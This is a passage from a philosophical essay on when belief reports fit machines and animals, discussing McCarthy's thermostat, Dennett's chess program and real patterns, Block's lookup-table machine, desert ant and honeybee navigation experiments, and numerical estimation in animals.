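If every useful belief report were true, we could verify one about a dog just by checking whether it helps us predict where the dog will lie down, without asking what connects the dog's state with its master and a study door. Machines are a good test of this idea because somebody usually knows how they work. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that even a thermostat has beliefs, and he gave one condition for such an attribution to be legitimate and another for it to be useful.

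McCarthy considers an attribution legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it. He thinks attributions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

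McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the temperature on the dial, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He credits it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and with the goal that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. He admits that people can study thermostats without attributing beliefs to them, and that he defends the practice partly to provoke people who find it sloppy.

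McCarthy doesn't think the thermostat understands the concept of being too cold, since the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. Glock later said something similar about that-clauses and dogs. The report also passes the truth-guarantee. Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees, and the thermostat's state is accurate if the air around its sensor is below 19. The reporter can hold fixed that the rest of the room is as warm as the air around the sensor, and that anything below 19 is too cold for the people living there. Given these anchors, the state can't be accurate unless the room is too cold. The state also depends on the temperature, controls the furnace, and can be wrong if the thermometer sticks, so the thermostat tracks whether the room is too cold.

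It is less clear that the report meets McCarthy's own condition. If we hear that Maria thinks the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain, depending on what else she wants and believes. The thermostat can only send a signal to the furnace. McCarthy refuses to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities", because he wants to ascribe such qualities one at a time. That is reasonable if X is unrelated to the belief, such as having a sense of humour. But what Maria might do about the cold is part of what we learn from the report about her, so we do seem to learn less from the same report about the thermostat.

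### A queen that comes out too early

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement, even a rough one, that it should get its queen out early. Cummins (1986) quotes the story in *Inexplicit Information*. He agrees that such descriptions are common and useful, and wants to know how they relate to what the machine actually represents.

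Cummins describes several ways a program could come to bring its queen out too early. It might have a general rule that makes it set itself the goal of moving its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which happen to arise early in most games. The machine then does represent the goal of moving its queen, although only while it is running, and Cummins finds this possibility boring. A more interesting program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which suits the later stages of a game, but few opening moves are aggressive enough, so it gets to the queen too soon. Another program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit these until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that the goal of bringing out the queen is really the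 opponent's in this case.

Finally, the program might contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen." Even then, Cummins denies that the machine believes it should do so, though the programmer may well have believed that deploying the queen early is a good idea. The machine carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. To be a belief, a representation must at least be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. The machine's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting these conditions, but the instruction does not.

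The queen report also seems to fail the truth-guarantee. In the program with the poor tactics, for example, the states that lead to a queen move might concern which pieces are under attack. Those states can all be accurate even if the queen should not come out early, and adding a harmless background fact about chess would not change that. The queen report would still help anyone who has to play against the program, whereas hardly anyone would have a use for the thermostat report, which passes the test.

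### Patterns that save a list

An interpretationist will probably conclude that the truth-guarantee is the wrong thing to ask about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett's version of interpretationism distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to work out, for example, a diver's path through the air. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it is for, so we expect a jogger's heart to beat faster on a hill. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to an agent and expect it to act rationally on them. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and buys a lot of tinned food, these movements have little in common physically, but they fit together if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. On Dennett's view, having this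 belief just is behaving in a pattern that we can capture effectively by attributing the belief.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. We can always transmit a picture made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots by listing the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, we can send this much shorter rule instead. If a few dots break the rule, we add a list of exceptions. According to Dennett, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. A picture of random dots has no pattern, because nothing shorter than the list will reproduce it.

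This makes the presence of a pattern a matter of degree. Geometry Matters reproduces six increasingly noisy images by Tyler Millhouse. Each is 65 kilobytes uncompressed. After compression they are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, so compression saves nothing on the last image.

Dennett connects patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell goes off. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. A self-reproducing machine of this kind would occupy about ten trillion cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer could predict what the computer does by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks. She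 could instead work out White's best move and predict the cells that represent it. This would save her a vast amount of work, though she would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

Jerry Fodor thinks such a pattern must come from matching structures inside the agent, like sentences in the brain. Dennett replies that the pattern might result from many small processes, none of which represents it. The shape of a bird's wing follows aerodynamic principles, but nothing in the bird needs to represent them. On this view, the designer need not withdraw the remark just because the chess program contains no sentence about queens.

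### Counting the saving

We can roughly estimate how much attributing beliefs to a chess program shortens a description of its moves. Suppose the program makes 40 moves in every game and always has 30 legal moves available. Specifying each move takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, so a plain list of its moves takes about 196 bits per game. Dennett says that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess. If this always leaves three candidates, and the program always plays one of them, specifying each move takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a game takes about 63 bits. We also need perhaps 5,000 bits, counted only once, to state the goals and the beliefs about the board that we attribute to the program.

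Alternatively, we could write out the program. Suppose it is a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes. Given the opponent's moves, the program determines every reply, so we don't have to list anything else.

Suppose we record every minute for a day whether a thermostat has the heating on. A plain list takes 1,440 bits. If we also know the room temperature at each minute, we can reproduce the list from a rule giving the two temperatures at which the heating switches on and off, which might take 100 bits. A description in terms of beliefs needs the same two temperatures to specify what the thermostat believes and when, and must also include what it does as a result, so it might take 150 bits.

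| Behaviour to describe | Plain list | Mechanism or rule | Beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, one day | 1,440 bits | 100 bits | 150 bits |
| Chess program, 1,000 games | 196,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 68,000 bits |
| Chess program, 100,000 games | 19.6 million bits | 1 million bits | 6.3 million bits |

Attributing beliefs to the thermostat is much simpler than giving the plain list, but no simpler than giving the switching rule. McCarthy suggests that attributing beliefs helps when we consider all possible thermostats, because their mechanisms differ more than the beliefs we would ascribe to them. But the rule "it switches the heating on when the room is a degree too cold" also applies to all these thermostats.

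Attributing beliefs and desires to the chess program gives the shortest description of a thousand games. After about 16,000 games, the program's own code is shorter, because it makes no errors that we have to list. From then on, the intentional stance saves labour rather than bits. McCarthy gives this saving of labour as a reason to ascribe beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing, because simulating the program might be a billion times too slow and we often can't observe its current state. But how much labour an attribution saves depends on who is predicting. A fast enough computer might have no use for the chess program's beliefs, and it would be strange if the program lost them whenever such a computer was used to predict its moves. Dennett can avoid this result because he requires only that a description improve on a plain list of the system's behaviour, but by that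 standard the thermostat has beliefs too.

Most of the saving comes from treating the program as a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The remark about the queen adds only a little. If it lets us pick out the right move from the last three candidates once a game, it saves about 1.6 bits per game. "It tends to bring its queen out early" would save as much and be as short, without attributing any belief about queens to the program. Attributing a belief should help us predict more than the habit the belief is supposed to explain. If a person thinks she should get her queen out early, she will probably advise a friend to do the same, clear a pawn out of the queen's way, and perhaps change her mind after losing a few games. We have no reason to expect any of this from the programs Cummins describes.

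### A machine that looks up its answers

Even an attribution that predicts a great deal may not be enough. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible conversation of some fixed length, say an hour, on any topic. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into that time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. Block thinks this machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers is that of its programmers.

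Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a person could make any of a thousand sensible remarks at each of twenty turns, the machine would need a reply for each of 10⁶⁰ conversations, which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which is about what intelligence consists in, but it matters to anyone who uses conversation as evidence, because any actual machine that talks this well has to produce its answers in some other way.

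Requiring belief attributions to save more effort would also fail to exclude Block's machine, because its table is so large. "It looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line" is a very short description, but we can't use it to predict a single answer without the table. If we treat the machine as believing that the cat is in the garden, we can predict many of its answers with almost no effort, so few things would qualify more clearly as believers by this measure.

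Block's machine therefore forces interpretationists to choose between two views that William Child distinguished in 1994. On pure interpretationism, being suitably interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them. On supplemented interpretationism, it is sufficient only if some further background conditions hold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use this distinction in *AI Wellbeing* to argue that some agents built on language models have beliefs.

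Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Dennett the condition that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. This is meant to exclude thermometers and should exclude thermostats too, although according to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes counts thermostats as having beliefs. The condition doesn't obviously exclude Block's machine. Davidson's language requirement could supplement it, but that requirement admits the machine and excludes the dog. Cummins's conditions on belief would be a better supplement here, because the machine does not use a stored line as a premise for inferring anything.

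Another possible condition is that a single state must guide many of the agent's responses. When Maria learns that the cat has gone out to the garden, she changes her answers to many questions, such as whether it is indoors, whether it might get wet, and whether to shut the back door. In Block's machine these answers are separate entries, connected only by what the programmers had in mind, and the programmers could have changed one without changing the others. It is hard to say whether the machine tracks where the cat is. The entry it reaches depends on what someone has told it about the cat, but to say that it tracks the cat's location, we would have to count an enormous assortment of entries as one kind of state.

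The pure view has some intuitive support as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know next to nothing about what goes on in his head. If we then opened his head and found Block's table, a pure interpretationist would have to say that the discovery was irrelevant to what he believes, but I suspect most people would be less sure.

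### Two interpretations of Ella

Different attributions can also be equally useful. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones both interpret Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but each simplifies her in a different way and expects some errors. Suppose they each make the same thousand predictions about her, each with two possible outcomes. They agree and are right 850 times, and agree and are wrong 50 times. In the remaining 100 cases they disagree, and each is right in 50, so both are right 900 times in total. If nothing about the disputed cases helps either do better, their records give us no reason to prefer one interpretation.

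Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about whether Brown or Jones describes Ella's real beliefs, even if they disagree about something as momentous as whether she will take her own life. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat his own wrong prediction as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that Ella would order lobster. Dennett concedes that the details of Ella's last moments would favour Brown, but he says that neither interpreter could see them from the intentional stance.

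McCarthy doubts that such cases arise in practice. He compares interpreting a machine with solving a cryptogram. We can never prove that a cryptogram has only one solution, but people almost never find two unless the text is very short. If there were radically different and equally good ways of ascribing beliefs, he argues, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities about our acquaintances. But Jones might not notice any, because he has only one interpretation of Ella and attributes its failures to noise.

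A thermostat, like a very short cryptogram, can be interpreted in more than one way. We could say it believes that the room is too hot, or that the air around its sensor is too hot. Both accounts predict that the heating will stay off if somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat in a cold room. But the thermostat is mistaken on the first account and correct on the second, so we have the same problem as with Fido and the plastic bone. McCarthy proposes that a system believes something only if every reasonably good way of ascribing beliefs to it includes that belief. If both accounts of the thermostat are reasonably good, then it has neither belief. To prefer the first, we have to appeal to something besides the predictions, such as the fact that people install thermostats to keep rooms comfortable.

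### What else the reports might be about

Curry's distinction between everyday attitudes of belief and the states that cognitive scientists posit offers a way to settle the dispute about the queen. On his view, a theory of cognitive states has to explain how they produce behaviour, but a theory of attitudes doesn't, because people who attribute attitudes are interested in an agent's overall pattern of activity. For example, he says that his cats, meowing at 7:28 one evening, believe that it is dinner time, although he doesn't feed them until nine. He can be right about this whatever psychologists discover about how cats' minds work. Similarly, Dennett's designer could be right about the program's attitude while Cummins is right that the program has no corresponding state.

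This works only if the overall pattern is rich enough to count as an attitude, and the early queen moves on their own look more like a habit. On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory, which Curry accepts as an account of attitudes, a belief is a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. Ella, who in Dennett's example may also think that she should get her queen out early, might feel uneasy while it is hemmed in and be surprised when a strong player advises her to leave it there. The program shares only her tendency to move the queen. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Schwitzgebel treats anything with part of the usual pattern as a borderline believer, so the program would be a borderline case at best. Block's machine has far more of the outward pattern, but presumably none of the thoughts and feelings.

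Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no need to include feelings. They argue that if we met advanced aliens, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. But even without feelings, Schwitzgebel's theory would require dispositions to think, such as dispositions to draw conclusions, and these also distinguish Ella from the program.

Christopher Gauker rejects an assumption that all these views share, that we attribute beliefs in order to explain what people do. In "Belief Attribution as Indirect Communication" (2020), he treats an attribution as a way of communicating, roughly by speaking on the believer's behalf. If a customer asks when a parcel arrived and the only person who saw it is at lunch, her colleague may say, "She thinks it came on Friday." The colleague is telling the customer what she would say if she were there, not explaining her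 behaviour. An owner who says that her cat thinks it is time to be fed might also be speaking for the cat, which can't ask in words.

The designer's remark about the queen fits this account less well, because he seems to be telling us how the program will play rather than speaking for it. Gauker could answer that the prediction depends entirely on the habit and that "it thinks" adds nothing. The calculation above supports him on this remark, but not on Heddy and the hurricane, since no single habit connects boarding up windows with buying tinned food.

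### Finding the fault

If an attribution keeps predicting what a system will do in new situations, that is good evidence that something in the system, or in how it interacts with its surroundings, produces the pattern in its behavior. It is weaker evidence that a single state is responsible, and weaker still that this state has the truth condition given in the belief report.

McCarthy describes a heating problem in his own house. To explain why it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because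 saying so may help someone fix it. An observer who judged only by what the heating does would have no reason to say this.

His example of a shared computer shows how an attribution can be useful before we know whether it is true. When the system won't run a user's program, it may believe that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs something unavailable. Each of these beliefs would lead us to expect the same refusal. An engineer can test for each with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works, and she needs to, because a larger quota will help only if the system believes the user has used up his current one. Similarly, the designer of the chess program that loses its queen might have to delete an instruction, change how the program scores aggressive moves, or teach it to protect its knights, and he can't tell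 which from "it thinks it should get its queen out early."

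## Ants, bees and rats that find their way: tracking in a form unlike a sentence

Biologists find out what guides an animal home much as that chess programmer would have to, by changing one thing at a time and seeing where the animal goes wrong. For decades they have done this with *Cataglyphis*, desert ants that forage alone on the bare salt pans of the Sahara and lay no scent trails. One of these ants may wander more than 100 metres before it finds a dead insect. It then runs straight back to the nest instead of retracing its steps, and anyone watching might well say that it believes the nest is in that direction.

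### Adding up a journey

Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual Navigation in Insects*, call path integration the ant's fundamental way of navigating. As it walks, the ant keeps measuring its heading, mostly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and the distance it covers. It combines these into a home vector, a running record of how far away the nest is and in which direction. It doesn't have to remember the route. Suppose it is at a distance r from the nest and takes a short step of length Δs, at an angle δ to the line from the nest to where it is. Its distance r and its bearing φ from the nest then change as follows:

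Δr = Δs cos δ

Δφ = (Δs sin δ) / r

For example, an ant 10 metres due north of its nest might walk 10 centimetres in a direction 60 degrees east of north. It ends up 5 centimetres further from the nest, and its bearing shifts by about half a degree. It can update its record of distance and bearing and forget the step. The way home is always the reverse of the current bearing.

In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, Müller and Wehner (1988) controlled the ants' outward routes and found that the ants only approximate the vector sum a human navigator would work out. After an outward trip with one sharp bend, an ant sets off home at an angle to the correct course. According to Wehner and colleagues, these errors usually cancel out on natural trips because of how the ants move. They also warn against assuming that the ants' brains compute whatever formula fits the errors.

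If someone picks up an ant at the food and carries it to unfamiliar ground, the ant walks parallel to the course it would have taken home, for about the same distance. It then searches in loops around the place where the nest would have been, which biologists call the fictive nest.

### Stilts and stumps

In 1996 Wehner and colleagues thought that the ant measured distance mainly by the flow of images across its eyes, perhaps with some help from its legs. Ten years later an experiment showed that the legs matter much more than that. Biologists trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder and caught them there. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. They then put each ant, with a piece of food in its jaws, into a parallel channel and noted where it stopped running home and began to search. Afterwards they returned the ants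 to the nest, and tested them again once they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. Each group had 25 ants.

| Legs | Median distance when altered at the feeder | Median distance when altered before setting out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The obvious explanation is that the ant keeps something like a count of its strides. Other ants, when filmed, had average strides of 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. An ant with normal legs therefore takes about 770 strides to reach the feeder. That many strides would cover 6.6 metres on stumps, which is roughly what happened, but only 11.4 metres on stilts, which is too short. The experimenters raised the second prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming that ants on stilts could walk faster, and so take longer strides, than the ones they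 had timed. That correction looks convenient, although a later analysis that allowed for stride frequency and body size agreed well with the results. The last column is harder to explain away, because the errors nearly vanish when the ant walks out and back on the same legs.

### What the ant is wrong about

There are at least two candidates for the truth condition of the ant's state:

(N1) The ant has gone so far, in such a direction, since it left the nest.

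(N2) The nest lies that far away, in the opposite direction.

On an ordinary trip, it makes no difference whether we take (N1) or (N2) as the truth condition of the ant's record. If we hold fixed that nobody has carried the ant anywhere, (N1) guarantees (N2), so "it believes the nest is over there" passes the truth-guarantee either way. But an ant that someone has carried to a test field still has an accurate record of its own walking. The ant has made no mistake if the truth condition is (N1), but it is wrong about where the nest is if the truth condition is (N2).

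The ant walks until the vector runs out and then looks for the nest, so it does more than keep a record of its walking. This use of the state favours (N2). *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* points out that small errors in the ant's compass and its measure of distance should make the nest's position less certain after a longer trip, and that this uncertainty can change how the ant behaves. Searching more widely makes sense when the nest's position is less certain.

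But it is hard to correct the ant's error. In another experiment, biologists caught 15 ants at a feeder 8 metres south of the nest and set them down within 2 centimetres of the nest entrance. None of them went home. They ran about 8 metres north and started searching there. One stumbled into the entrance, but it hurried out and ran off like the others. Only ants that the experimenters had forced inside lost their home vector, and these headed for the feeder when they came out. Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, made ants repeat the run home along a familiar row of landmarks. Each run added to the vector, until the ants were running away from the nest. Andel and Wehner conclude that the ants don't rely on map-like information, such as that the nest is always south of the feeder.

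Malcolm's dog would leave the oak if it glimpsed the cat's tail in the maple. An ant at its own nest entrance has much better evidence than that, but ignores it. This limits the sense in which the ant tracks where the nest is, though its state may still be about the nest. The state depends on the nest's location only as long as the ant's own walking is what moves it toward or away from the nest.

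Landmarks can redirect the ant without correcting its vector. Biologists placed four black cylinders around a nest, and later set up the same array a few metres to one side of the fictive nest where an ant was searching. The ant went to the cylinders and searched among them. When the biologists took them away, it went back to the place given by its vector. Two states seem to have been guiding the ant, without either changing the other. As with Ralph, who had two opinions of one man, we can apply the truth-guarantee to one state at a time. But "it believes the nest is over there" is incomplete until we know which state the speaker has in mind.

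The ants on stilts had walked to the feeder on normal legs, so their record of the distance was accurate when they arrived. The error arose on the way back, because each long stride counted as a normal one. It is therefore probably wrong to say that they believed the nest was 15 metres away, natural as that description is. After 12 metres, an ant on stilts has passed the nest but still has some of its vector left, so it underestimates how far it has come and thinks the nest is still ahead.

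### Animals that may have maps

A home vector relates the ant to one place. If an animal had a map, it could also work out how to get from one feeding place to another. Some ants can't do this even on familiar ground. Biologists trained Australian desert ants, *Melophorus bagoti*, to go out to a feeder by one path and home by another. When they took ants that had almost reached the nest and put them down on their usual outward path, the ants began to search instead of heading home or back along the path, although they had walked it many times.

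*The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein 2023) describes cognitive maps as well established in mammals but long disputed in insects. Much of the classic evidence comes from rats. In 1946 Edward Tolman and his colleagues taught rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked it and offered them 18 alleys fanning out in different directions. More than a third chose one that led almost exactly to where the food had been, though a lamp near the food may have helped them. Richard Morris's experiments in the 1980s are more convincing. He trained rats to find a platform hidden just under the surface of cloudy water. They could swim straight to it from a new starting point, and when he removed it they kept searching where it had been.

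Such a rat's state depends on where the platform is relative to the room, rather than on a series of movements. If that state is accurate if and only if there is something to stand on at that spot, we can say that the rat believes the platform is over there, as long as we take it as given that the pool contains nothing else to stand on. When the platform is gone, the rat is mistaken about the place, because it had no practised route from its new starting point to be mistaken about.

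The evidence about honeybees is harder to assess. In most early experiments, when researchers caught a bee and released it elsewhere, it flew off in the direction that would have been right from where they caught it, just as a desert ant would. Radar later let researchers follow the bees for longer. After discovering the mistake, many turned and flew more or less directly to the hive. They might have been using a map, or remembering separate views, each with a compass direction for home. In 2014, researchers tried to rule out the second explanation by anaesthetising bees, which shifted their internal clocks and so disrupted their use of the sun as a compass. Once these bees had discovered their mistake, they still got home as quickly and accurately as bees that had not been anaesthetised.

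The researchers took this to prove that bees have a map. Thirteen others disagreed later that year in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014). The bees could have found their way by matching views, and that explanation has to be excluded. Wehner and colleagues describe ants with no vector left that found their way home from 30 metres away. The ants only had to move so that the skyline came to look more like their memory of it from the nest, which can look like using a map. A bee in the air can see landmarks from much further off than an ant can, and it doesn't need a working clock to match a view.

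The dance in which a forager shows other bees where she has found food provides further evidence. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Gallistel (2011), in *Prelinguistic Thought*, describes experiments by Randolf Menzel and colleagues with bees that already used one feeder and had followed a dance about another. When these bees found their own feeder empty, they flew directly to the other place if the two places lay in similar enough directions from the hive. Gallistel concludes that the bees had put both places on one map. But a bee could also find the second place by subtracting one vector from another, and whether bees do this is unresolved. *Honey Bees Get Map Coordinates from the Dance*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues including Gallistel and Menzel, defends the map interpretation. Experiments published in 2025 examined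 whether bees that follow a dance expect to see the landscape the dancer flew over.

We can identify some of a bee's errors without settling this. Gallistel also reports experiments in which researchers moved a hive overnight. The hive had been beside a field boundary that ran east to west, and they moved it to a similar boundary that ran north to south. The next day was overcast. The bees flew along the new boundary and found food where they expected it, but their dances indicated the direction it would have been in at the old site. Other bees made the same mistake, so they found the food too.

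Suppose the food at the old site was to the east. As long as the boundary also ran east, we could correctly say either that a bee believed the food lay along the boundary or that it believed the food lay to the east. At the new site the first belief is true and the second is false. When Fido digs up a plastic bone, he behaves the same way whether or not he has made a mistake. The bee's behavior gives us more evidence about what it believes, because it flies in one direction and dances in another. This is evidence that it had both beliefs and was wrong about how the boundary lay in relation to the sun.

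### Recombining the parts

The direction and distance in a bee's dance vary separately, and the scent on the dancer's body helps other bees find the right flowers. This is one reason to think of the bee's state as a sentence made of several words, as Peter Carruthers does. In a passage quoted in Hutto's *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* (2013), he says that a honeybee's thought that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive really is composed of the concepts of nectar, 200 metres (or some similar measure), north and hive.

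One standard test of this is Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which Quilty-Dunn (2020) discusses in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of. So someone who can think that Bill is tall and that Mary is tired must also be able to think that Bill is tired. Carruthers accepts only a weak form of the constraint, on which a concept must combine with some of the thinker's other concepts but not necessarily all. The bee easily meets this weak form, since it can replace 200 metres with 400, or north with east. But its dance gives us no reason to think that it could apply the idea of 200 metres to the width of a lake.

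The desert ant does worse. Collett, Collett and Wehner, in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, showed that it can also use path integration to get back to food, by recalling an earlier state of its record and comparing it with the current one. But the ant seems to have a single vector that it can follow in either direction, rather than one thought about the nest and another about the food. When experimenters made the way home differ from the way out, every outward vector the ants learned was the reverse of the homeward one.

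Quilty-Dunn doubts that failing such tests shows that an animal has no concepts. A creature might store a symbol for horses but have too little working memory to use it except when it sees a horse. Quilty-Dunn argues that if a memory chip would let the creature use the same symbol freely, it already has the concept. On this view a concept is a stored symbol, and the ability to recombine it is only evidence that the creature has it. But without the chip the creature lacks the ability that we have been calling a concept, whatever it has stored. We may not need to choose between these uses of the word, but whether the bee could entertain our proposition depends on what it can do now.

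Maps, like sentences, have parts that can be recombined. If we move the mark for a feeder, the map shows the feeder somewhere else. Elisabeth Camp has argued that an animal could think with maps, but that maps can express less than sentences can. Each mark has to go in a particular place, so an ordinary map can't show that there is food somewhere without showing where, or that every clover field has nectar. Mapmakers can get around some limits with special symbols, such as a cross over a closed road, but each new symbol makes the map a little more like text.

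In another way, maps express more than we might want to attribute. A map of 20 places fixes the distances between 190 pairs of them. If a bee has such a map, the truth-guarantee lets us report a belief about every pair. A bee that flies from one feeder to another uses its information about the distance between them, but most of the other 189 distances may never guide anything it does. This is one more reason to require tracking as well.

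Gallistel denies that there is a deep difference between maps and symbolic statements, since a computer can store either as an arrangement of symbols in its memory. He may be right about storage, but a computer can produce the sentence "the feeder is north of the hive" from its map only if it also has a program that reads the map that way. We would need separate evidence that the bee has anything like that program.

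### About eight

Many animals can also tell which of two groups is larger without counting. Their success often depends on the ratio between the numbers rather than the difference. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the animal represents number by an analogue magnitude, a quantity in the brain that grows with the number of things, like the level of water in a jug filled a cup at a time. This quantity varies from one occasion to the next, even when the number is the same.

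Suppose that an animal's estimates of a number *n* are spread around *n* in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15*n*. If it compares two independent estimates and picks the larger, it will do about as well as this:

| Numbers | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | over 99% |
| 8 and 12 | 97% |
| 8 and 9 | 71% |
| 16 and 18 | 71% |

When the animal sees eight berries, about two thirds of its estimates will fall between 6.8 and 9.2. It would be odd to call its state inaccurate if there turned out to be nine. If so, "it believes there are eight" fails the truth-guarantee, because the state can be accurate when there aren't eight berries. "It believes there are more than four" and "it believes there are between six and ten" both pass, although nothing special happens in the animal at six or ten. "About eight" is probably the closest description in English.

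Beck has argued that such states violate the generality constraint. The animal can represent 8 as fewer than 16, and 9 as fewer than 18, but it apparently can't represent 8 as fewer than 9. A defender of the constraint could reply that the animal picks 9 over 8 more often than chance, so it can make the comparison, though unreliably. This reply is less convincing for 80 and 81, where the animal would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

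Not all animal judgments of number work like this. Cheng (2016), in *The Situational Structure of Primate Beliefs*, mentions an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could choose correctly between 3 and 4 but not between 3 and 8, a much easier ratio. Perhaps they were tracking each item separately and could manage only about four. If so, "it believes there are three" may fit them better than it fits an animal that relies on magnitudes. Researchers have even disputed whether bees respond to number at all or only to visual patterns that correlate with it. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* (2026) reports a new analysis that accounts for what bees can see and supports the view that they respond to number.

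The desert ant, too, seems to represent distance as a magnitude, since it finds its nest less precisely after a longer trip. Reporting its belief as "the nest is 10.2 metres away" would be far too exact, but "over there" is vague in roughly the right way.

### Features, individuals and situations

These examples leave open whether the ant thinks about its nest as a particular thing. Some philosophers suggest that many animals have only feature-placing contents, such as "food here", which represent a feature as present without picking out an object that has it. The English sentence "It's raining" has this kind of content. The content of the ant's state might be only "home, that way, that far".

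Modest propositional content requires more. The animal must be able to think about a particular thing, attribute a property to it, and reuse each of these abilities in some other thoughts. It need not satisfy the full generality constraint, or have any idea of "all", "or" or "not". Suppose an animal sees A smiling and B frowning on one day, and B smiling and A frowning on the next. An animal that only registers features should respond in the same way on both days, because the same features are present, while one that attributes them to individuals can respond differently.

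This test is weaker than it looks, at least for animals that navigate, because they could pass it without thinking of A or B as an individual. If A is on the left and B is on the right, an animal could tell the two days apart by registering a frown together with B's features on the right one day, and a frown together with A's features on the left the next. It is better evidence if an animal recognises the same thing despite changes and adds to what it has learned about it. Gallistel describes experiments by Nicola Clayton and colleagues with jays that bury thousands of pieces of food. The jays return first to the foods they like best, but they skip a store of worms if they have learned since burying it that worms go bad in the time that has passed. That is hard to explain unless the jay can apply new information to a store it can't see. We have no such reason to think that the ant that ran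 out of its own nest has any idea of the nest beyond the place where its vector ends.

Cheng offers another option, that the beliefs of other primates relate them to states of affairs and not to propositions. A chimpanzee's belief might concern a dominant animal's being a certain distance from some food. Marcus said something similar about belief in general, but Cheng also draws on experiments about memory. Chimpanzees are remarkably good at remembering where numerals appeared on a screen after they have disappeared, which suggests that they store information differently from us. Cheng admits that this doesn't prove anything about belief. The experiments also don't favour states of affairs in particular, because they concern the format in which information is stored, and a map and a sentence can represent the same state of affairs.

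Hutto goes further and denies that the most basic beliefs have content that could be true or false. On his view they are directed at situations without representing them as being a certain way, and talk of animals' brains extracting and combining information is only a metaphor. He can point out that we have struggled to choose between (N1) and (N2). If he is right, the ant's state has no truth condition, so we can't use the truth-guarantee to justify a report about it. But the ants' errors are systematic. Ants on stumps start searching more than four metres too soon, and ants on stilts about five metres too late. It is hard to describe either error without mentioning how far the ant would have to walk to be right.

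## Animals that find food by exclusion: when behaviour looks like a logical judgment

Some animals find things by ruling places out, and we are tempted to credit them with reasoning as well as a belief about where something is. The oldest example is a story told by the Stoic logician Chrysippus in the third century BC. A dog chasing a rabbit comes to a three-way fork in the path. It sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing.

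We could simply say that the dog believes the rabbit went down the third path. But it is tempting to say that the dog reasons like this:

(C1) The rabbit went down A, B or C.

(C2) It did not go down A.

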